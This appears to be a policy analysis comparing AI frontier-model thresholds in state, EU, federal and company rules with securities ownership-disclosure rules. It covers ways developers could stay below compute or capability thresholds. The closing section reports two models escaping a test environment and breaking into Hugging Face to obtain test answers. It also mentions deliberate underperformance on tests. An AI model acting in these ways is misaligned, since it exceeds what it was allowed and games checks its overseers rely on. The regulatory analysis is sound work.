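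Frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it.

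The revenue test exempts small companies, but it can also exempt a company with a powerful model. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and earned $100 million from customers is not a large developer, however much compute it uses. A company whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $4 billion in a year does not become a large developer until the following January.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's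 maximum is $1 million per violation.

Some of New York's provisions closely resemble ownership rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a "person", much like the group rule in Section 13(d). California's definitions have no such phrase. New York's wording might help if several companies split a training run, though officials would still have to prove that the companies acted together. In New York, a large developer that is privately held must also name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more.

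Neither state requires a developer to wait for officials to approve a model. In New York, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model, but the statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contact details.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

California and New York require large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they test for them. Neither state sets a capability threshold itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing this voluntarily in their Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework, respectively.

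These documents have covered similar dangers, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but they describe the thresholds differently. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a capability was "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind has called its thresholds "critical capability levels". One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, has been whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

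SB 53 makes these promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A similar ownership rule would let each investor choose its own disclosure threshold and raise it later, provided it explained why. This flexibility is useful because companies are still learning which tests predict danger, but it also allows a company that expects to cross a threshold to change the threshold first.

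### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

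The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", a selected group that gets it early. This limited release may come well before the public one. The order does not require developers to submit a model or act on the government's findings, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

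The order doesn't define the threshold. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers will see the results of the government's tests only "as appropriate", and that officials have no deadline for responding. Without a published standard, a developer would struggle to challenge its designation. A secret threshold makes it hard for developers to aim just below it, but also hard for honest developers to plan.

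The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days is too short. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed the order but wanted the government to look beyond cybersecurity, to biological weapons and automated AI research. Rosen and O'Brien also note in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. Because the order's review period depends on a planned release, the government might never see such a model.

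The Trump administration finished its AI framework at the start of August, but the White House gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials presented it to AI companies on 4 August, and sources told Mitchell (2026, *SCOOP*) that the administration would not share it with the public. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

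Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are reportedly exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering including open-weight models later.

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Two weeks after the controls were imposed, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

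*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the president, argues that together these steps amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The charge has also come from a think tank on the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and saw the events of June as confirmation.

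The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, by contrast, argues that Section 3(c) rules out an AI equivalent of drug approval, but that the order also creates a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a future licensing system would need.

Both readings can be right, because the June interventions did not rely on the order's threshold. The agencies were not due to finish their benchmark until August. The government's leverage came from export law and from companies' fear that it would use that law again. Officials had acted similarly in 2025, when they told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence without first publishing a new limit. A developer that stays below the secret benchmark therefore can't be sure that officials will leave it alone. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June,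 but it is hard to judge whether the phrase still fits while the framework remains secret, because outsiders can't see what happens when a developer refuses a request.

### The six parts compared

The table compares these triggers with Section 13(d).

| Part | Section 13(d) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | Order 14409 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Power to vote or sell shares | Training compute, or capabilities and impact | Training compute, plus revenue for heavier duties | Cyber capability | Dangerous capabilities |
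| Line | More than 5% | More than 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission's judgement | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Classified | The company's choice |
| Unit | One investor or a group | A model, including its provider's later training | A model, including later modifications; revenue includes affiliates | A model | Usually a model |
| Clock | Usually five business days after crossing | Two weeks after crossing or expecting to cross | By release for model reports; regular summaries for internal deployment | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The company's choice, often before release |
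| Measurer | The investor | The developer, though the Commission can designate | The developer | The government | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Duty | Public filing | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | Publish reports; large developers must also follow a framework | None, because access is voluntary | Safeguards the company has promised |

The EU and state rules most resemble Section 13(d), so they may share its weaknesses. A developer, like an investor, knows the published threshold and measures for itself whether it has crossed it. Under Order 14409, the government does the measuring, but only for models that developers bring to it. Company frameworks differ most from ownership rules, because the same company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what happens when a model crosses it.

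### Is capability harder to measure than a shareholding?

Banks and brokers keep records of an investor's shares. When the SEC sued Elon Musk over his late Twitter filing, it could list how many shares he had bought after the deadline and at what average prices. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what an AI model can do, so a regulator has to estimate it from tests, and the results vary.

Suppose a regulator requires a review of any model that scores 70 or more on a test, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a model whose true level is 72 has about a one in four chance of scoring below 70 and escaping review. A model whose true level is 68 has the same chance of scoring above 70 and being reviewed unnecessarily. An investor with 4.9% of a company's shares faces no such uncertainty about a 5% disclosure threshold, because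 shares can be counted exactly.

This uncertainty also makes the threshold harder to game. An investor can stop at exactly 4.9%, and Nvidia could design the H20 to fall 1.3% below an export limit. But a developer that wanted no more than a 5% chance of reaching 70 would have to aim for a true level of about 65 and give up some capability that customers might pay for. The developer needs to leave this margin only if someone else runs the test, because a developer that tests its own model has more ways to influence the result.

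Ownership is also less exact than it looks, as the disputes over swaps, groups and investors' intentions showed. Section 13(d) still works because most investors' holdings don't raise these uncertainties.

Training compute is easier to record than capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to keep records and verify developers' reports. Regulators would then have something like a broker's statement, although a developer with its own data centre would have no outside record-keeper. Ansari also objects that the thresholds count only the compute used in training, not the compute used when people run the model, so even an exact total could be a poor guide to capability. Californian legislators seem to have recognised the verification problem. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change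 SB 53's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could check that a model is covered.

### Do developers want to hide what their models can do?

Capability thresholds should be harder to evade than the 5% ownership threshold, because developers usually want customers and investors to know how capable their models are. They publish test results and describe what each new model can do, whereas an investor who is still buying wants to keep the purchases secret. In April 2026, Anthropic itself announced that Mythos had powerful cyber capabilities, and the announcement led to Order 14409.

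Publicity at release helps a regulator less, because a pre-release review should already have finished by then. Developers also advertise abilities that attract customers, such as writing good software, more readily than abilities that attract few, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The two kinds of ability can overlap, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. A developer that advertised its model for repairing flaws would find it hard to tell officials that the model couldn't help exploit them.

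The incentive to advertise a model also depends on what happens after the announcement. Anthropic lost public access to two models within months of its announcement. Another developer with a similar model might now describe it more cautiously, or wait to describe it until it has a release date to protect. If reviews become longer or refusals more common, developers will have more reason to avoid disclosure, as some investors do.

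A company that uses a model only to speed up its own research has the least reason to advertise it, because it can benefit from the model in private, as an investor benefits from buying shares before the market finds out. SB 53 partly covers this case. Developers have to publish reports only when they make a model available to others, but large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

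Investors tend to hide their positions while they are buying and seek attention once they want support. Elliott, for example, chose to publish its 13% exposure to NRG because it was already campaigning and wanted other shareholders to take it seriously. AI developers may follow a similar pattern, with secrecy during training and internal use and publicity at launch. If so, regulators should worry most about the period before launch.

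### Can anyone repair the damage from a late report?

When an investor files late, the people who sold to it in the meantime lose money, and a court can estimate how much. The SEC put the loss at $150 million or more in Musk's case. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Compensation can't reverse a death, and a developer might not be able to pay for the worst cases.

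Penalties after the event therefore do less to protect people from AI than they do in securities markets. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $300 million. Even the EU's penalty might be small compared with the profit from an early launch or the harm from a dangerous one. This is a good reason to start the notification period before release, as the EU does by requiring notice when a developer expects to cross its threshold.

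But the contrast is easy to overstate. Musk's penalty was about 1% of what he had allegedly saved, so the loss went largely uncompensated even though a court could calculate it. Some consequences of ownership and mergers are also permanent. The *CSX* appeal ended too late to affect the vote that gave TCI and 3G their board seats, and Wollmann linked some unreviewed dialysis mergers to lower patient survival.

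Many late AI reports would also do no harm. If a developer notified the Commission three weeks late about a model that turned out to be safe, nobody outside the company would be worse off. Reviewing a safe model, however, delays useful products, including tools that hospitals and utilities could use to find flaws in their systems.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. That limits future harm but can't undo an attack that has already happened. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep their copies whatever the government later decides. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, yet the US framework reportedly exempts them. The exemption would matter less if every open-weight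 model trailed a closed model that the government had already tested. Officials would then have some warning of what the open-weight model could do, but still no chance to ask for safeguards before people downloaded it.

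## How could a developer stay below a compute threshold?

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by getting more capability out of each counted operation, or by doing some of the work where the rule doesn't count it. Published techniques could plausibly reduce the compute needed for a capability from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to below California's threshold of 10^26. There seems to be no documented case of a developer doing this to escape a legal duty. Developers would want the savings even without a threshold, because computing power is expensive.

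### Why regulators count compute

Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, that models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, though researchers have measured the first across many models and call the results scaling laws.

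Compute is also practical to count. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them. A cloud company can record a run of that size without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer might change a model's score on one benchmark without changing much else, but cutting compute while keeping the same training method makes the model worse.

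That argument holds only while the training method stays the same. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Its main US example was Executive Order 14110, which was issued in 2023 and required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU and state thresholds have the same problem.

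### Further training of a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If a rule counts only the original training run, a developer can stop below the threshold, fine-tune heavily, and end up with a total above it. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California do count it, which mostly closes this gap for a developer that does both stages itself.

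Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators ignore modifications using less than 15% of the original training compute, to avoid counting every small adjustment. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, and people had published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos derived the threshold from a scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Reducing error by 2%, the smallest drop they could confidently distinguish from chance, requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

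The calculation assumes that further training is about as productive as the original training, which is no longer a safe assumption. In reasoning training, a developer rewards a model for solving hard problems step by step, and a small amount of this training can raise the model's scores a great deal. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia started from a Meta model and ran a reinforcement learning stage that used less than 1% of the original training compute. The result scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training on reasoning written by another company's model, DeepSeek-R1, also contributed to this result.

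### Learning from an existing model

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability to as little as about a tenth.

A tenfold saving in compute is an optimistic estimate. In one set of cited experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of two and a half times. Some of the larger cited figures measure how much smaller the distilled model is, rather than how much compute it saves. Others come from kickstarting and reincarnation, two techniques that speed up reinforcement learning by using an already trained agent. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in roughly a tenth of the steps, but that doesn't establish the same saving for a large language model.

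Much of the saving also disappears if a rule counts the compute used to train the teacher. A joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of its teacher's training compute. Training both models would take 103% of the teacher's compute, but the article says that current policies typically count only the student's 3%. The EU does count the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, that compute was about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

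Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that the developer trains but never releases. The developer sells only student models that fall below the threshold. Because EU and California duties can begin before release, the developer would have to conceal the teacher to escape them, which would be evasion. But even if it reported the teacher, it could sell the students without triggering separate duties for them.

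Companies have a commercial reason to sell distilled models, which are smaller and therefore faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth.

### Growing a small model

Model expansion starts with a small trained model and adds untrained parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20–76%, depending on the technique.

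A developer can keep this saving even under a rule that counts every stage. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the expanded model needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model accounted for only 1% of the total. But a developer would need to save more than two-thirds to cut 3 × 10^26 FLOP to below 10^26, which is near the top of the range. The 76% result comes from an image model, and many of the others come from language models that are tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers didn't design most of these experiments to measure compute savings.

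### More computing at the time of use

Inference is the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A developer can improve the answers by having the model produce many attempts and choosing the best, or by letting it reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about 99% of the training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks but continues in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

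They doubt that this would often be worthwhile, because the developer saves compute once, in training, but uses more every time the model runs. Their figures allow a rough calculation. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would normally need about 10^12 FLOP to produce each token, or short piece of text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally need 10^11, and using a thousand times more compute to answer raises that to 10^14. The smaller model saves about 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 10^14 more FLOP per token of the answer, so the saving is gone after a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

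Extra inference is a more attractive way around a threshold for private or specialised use than for a popular chatbot, because it adds compute to every answer. A popular chatbot would soon give a billion answers, but a developer looking for flaws in important software might want only a few thousand very good ones. Outsiders are also less likely to notice what a model can do when its use is private or specialised.

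Ansari points out that this technique, unlike the others, requires no additional training. He compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches duties to inference. California's and New York's thresholds also count only training. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already meter the reasoning tokens in each request, so a lack of data isn't the obstacle for models that customers use over the internet. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no such record.

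Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers note that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming.

### How 3 × 10^26 becomes less than 10^26

Suppose a capability would require 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer could instead pre-train a smaller model, add reasoning training, and have it generate more reasoning before it answers.

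Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates what this is worth. The researchers plotted benchmark scores against pre-training compute for families of models such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then worked out how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. Their central estimate was about ten times, while the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute. If the gain is g and reasoning training adds the full 20%, the compute that counts toward the threshold is:

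counted compute = 1.2 × (3 × 10^26) ÷ g

| Gain (g) | Counted compute (FLOP) | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^26 | EU and California |
| 3.2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | EU and California |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^25 | EU only |
| 100 | 3.6 × 10^24 | Neither |

The developer needs a gain of more than 3.6 to get below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and more than 36 to get below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 1 to 100, so a gain above 3.6 is plausible, but one above 36 would be unusually large.

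Epoch AI also found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. Reasoning training alone would leave this developer slightly above California's threshold, and adding longer thinking, which nobody counts, would take it below.

These gains appear mainly on tests of mathematics and science. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and scores barely changed on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. A smaller model could therefore match a larger one at solving equations and still be worse at other things. This offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because programming is among the subjects that benefit most from reasoning.

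DeepSeek-R1 shows that a capable model can fall below both thresholds. Epoch AI puts its base model at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its reasoning training at about 6 × 10^23, for a total of 3.6 × 10^24. R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's emergence had led EU policymakers to consider changing their threshold. US export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, which gave it an obvious reason to economise on compute that was unrelated to EU law.

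Reasoning training may not continue to use so little compute. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that developers were increasing the compute they used for it about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training. The EU and California count this compute, so heavy reasoning training will bring a developer closer to their thresholds much as pre-training would. The compute a model uses to think longer when answering users would still not count.

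### Training spread across sites or firms

Spreading a training run across several data centres doesn't reduce the total compute, so it doesn't keep a developer below a threshold that counts all the compute used for a model. But it may make it harder for outsiders to see that the data centres are being used to train the same model.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of such thresholds, discusses proposals to make data centres verify any customer using enough compute to train a regulated model. A developer could avoid the check by keeping its use of each data centre below that amount, much as TCI kept each bank's holding in CSX below 5%.

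Splitting a run this way is difficult because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters, and distance slows the exchange. When Hyperdimensional discussed the problem in 2024, nobody knew whether a run could be split across data centres owned by different companies or across different types of chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that both leading AI companies and smaller groups have kept publishing more efficient methods for splitting runs. They have ordinary reasons for this research, since a developer may find it easier to get two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one.

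Developers can also divide the work between firms. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama, and its reinforcement learning stage used far less than one-third of the original model's training compute, the EU's threshold for modified models.

Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, appears to be far above the compute threshold. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and added more pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026), a Cursor co-founder said that only a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi, which would mean Cursor used three times as much compute as the original model.

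eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. A developer found the connection by noticing the base model's name in Cursor's configuration. A regulator that relied on the announcement wouldn't have known to add another company's compute to Cursor's own. Nothing suggests that Cursor was trying to avoid a threshold.

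### Has anyone done this to avoid a rule?

Public sources describe models that fall below a compute threshold and techniques that could keep them there, but apparently no case of a developer using those techniques to avoid the threshold. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor other governments with compute thresholds had an independent technical way to check for undisclosed runs, or for distillation and distributed training used to get around the threshold.

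Developers also had little reason to avoid the US threshold while it existed. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024. About 20 models appeared to have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the duties attached to it hadn't yet taken effect.

Researchers could look for a cluster of models just below a threshold, as they did with mergers. But companies often keep their compute figures secret, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26. Internal documents, like TCI's emails in *CSX*, would be better evidence, especially if they showed that a developer had shortened a planned run after its lawyers explained the rule.

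Without such documents, cost explains the same behaviour. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in computing, assuming optimistic rental prices. At that price, the developer in the worked example would save about $185 million by reducing its run from 3 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^25, with or without a threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts this with banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold works against that aim, whereas a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to cut an expense they already want to cut.

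Developers can also use a lot of compute to find a training method that needs less of it, while adding little to the total counted toward the threshold. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) reports that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments.

A developer that competes at the frontier still has a strong reason to cross the threshold. If it finds a method that is ten times more efficient, it can use that method in a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and get a much better model than if it stopped below 10^26. By contrast, an investor who stops at 4.9% only misses out on a few more shares. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to stay below the threshold if they would otherwise end up just above it, or if they don't need the best model on the market.

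### Are compute thresholds still worth having?

Hyperdimensional argues that if regulators keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, and smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities below it. But if regulators leave it alone, more and more ordinary companies will cross it as chips get cheaper.

A developer that is willing to wait may not need to game the threshold at all, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a capability that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^26 in a year. At the faster rate, it will reach that level in about three months.

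Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups and would mostly examine harmless models. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

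The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Hyperdimensional would accept reporting requirements for the largest runs, and Ansari, who wants rules for inference, still considers compute thresholds useful for early screening. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers list ways that compute counts mislead, but they expect new capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

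If they are right, a filter should catch the first model with a dangerous capability but miss many of the cheaper ones that follow. Such a filter is useful to a government that wants early warning, for instance so that hospitals and utilities can strengthen their defences. It is much less useful if safety depends on every developer of such a model adding safeguards. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had similar scores to o1 but fell below both thresholds.

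Transformer also argues that secret training is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden runs, but it doesn't cover distilling someone else's model or letting a model think longer when it is used. With either method, a developer could report all of its training compute truthfully and still stay below the threshold.

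## How could a developer influence whether a capability threshold counts as crossed?

A capability threshold could cover a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which fell below both compute thresholds. But the developer usually decides which version of a model to test, when to test it, which tools and how much compute to use, and how hard the testers try. It often also decides what the threshold's wording means. Each of these decisions can change whether the model counts as having crossed the threshold.

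### What the developer decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and any other evidence, and uses "holistic judgment" to recommend whether the threshold should count as crossed. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation.

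The choice of version matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A test of the finished product may therefore measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions on one biology test, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that counted them as failures would get a lower score from the same answers.

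Whether a model that is still improving is found to have crossed a threshold can depend on when the developer tests it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reported in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that OpenAI tested after every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), Anthropic after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Those intervals may be out of date, and OpenAI's 2025 framework largely lets the company decide when to test during development, based on its own forecasts of risk.

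### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a rule requires a review of any model that solves at least 70% of 20 hacking tasks. One model always solves 8 of them, never solves 4, and has a 10% chance of solving each of the other 8 on any one attempt. If testers allow k attempts and count a task as solved when at least one succeeds, the model will on average solve:

tasks solved = 8 + 8 × (1 − 0.9^k)

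| Attempts per task (k) | Tasks solved, on average | Score | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 44% | No |
| 4 | 10.8 | 54% | No |
| 12 | 13.7 | 69% | No |
| 16 | 14.5 | 73% | Yes |
| 64 | 16.0 | 80% | Yes |

The figures are invented, but 12 and 16 are both realistic and defensible numbers of attempts. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs the model to succeed only once, while one who gets locked out after a failure needs it to succeed on the first try.

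OpenAI counted success in two ways when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. In simulated networks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, and it passed 12 of 15. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI averaged single-attempt results over three runs to measure consistency. If a rule sets a score but not the number of attempts, a developer can influence whether its model crosses the threshold by choosing how many attempts to allow.

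A small difference in test scores can matter near a threshold. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of its framework's two thresholds. The older model scored 87% on CVE-Bench and the newer one 90%. With 34 challenges run three times each, that is a difference of about three successes in 102 runs, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also had evidence from the simulated networks, where the newer model did much better.

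### Weak elicitation

A developer can also get a lower score by putting less effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better methods.

Tests of GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors show how much testers' effort can affect the outcome. In one simulated network, earlier models could break into a server only if testers gave them certain memory addresses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after at least 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work, which a one-hour test would have missed.

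Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's programming software and the older GPT-5.2-thinking in Irregular's own software. The older model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and the newer one 86%, so the choice of software may have affected the scores. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder test of multi-stage attacks, so a developer that relied on that test alone could have reported a score of zero.

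There seems to be no public case of a developer deliberately using weak tests to keep a model below a threshold. Outsiders would struggle to spot one, because a low score could come from a weak test, a weak model, or a model that underperforms on purpose.

### Models that stay "experimental" or "internal"

Some duties begin only when a developer releases a model, so the developer may be able to postpone them by choosing how to label the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a safety report on it weeks later.

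A developer can also keep a model internal. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable, unreleased model. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

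A developer that wanted to avoid a duty could use a powerful model inside the company for months and describe the work as testing. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the second model internal for this reason.

Whether a company labels an activity a test or a deployment can also affect how closely it monitors the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A model could therefore get less monitoring during a test than during everyday internal use. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones, but the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

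### Rewriting the threshold

Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 framework left room to release one with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released something similar. To do so under the framework, OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, keep them stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

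In the same framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document again before any model reached "Critical", the higher threshold. It had not yet made that update when it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

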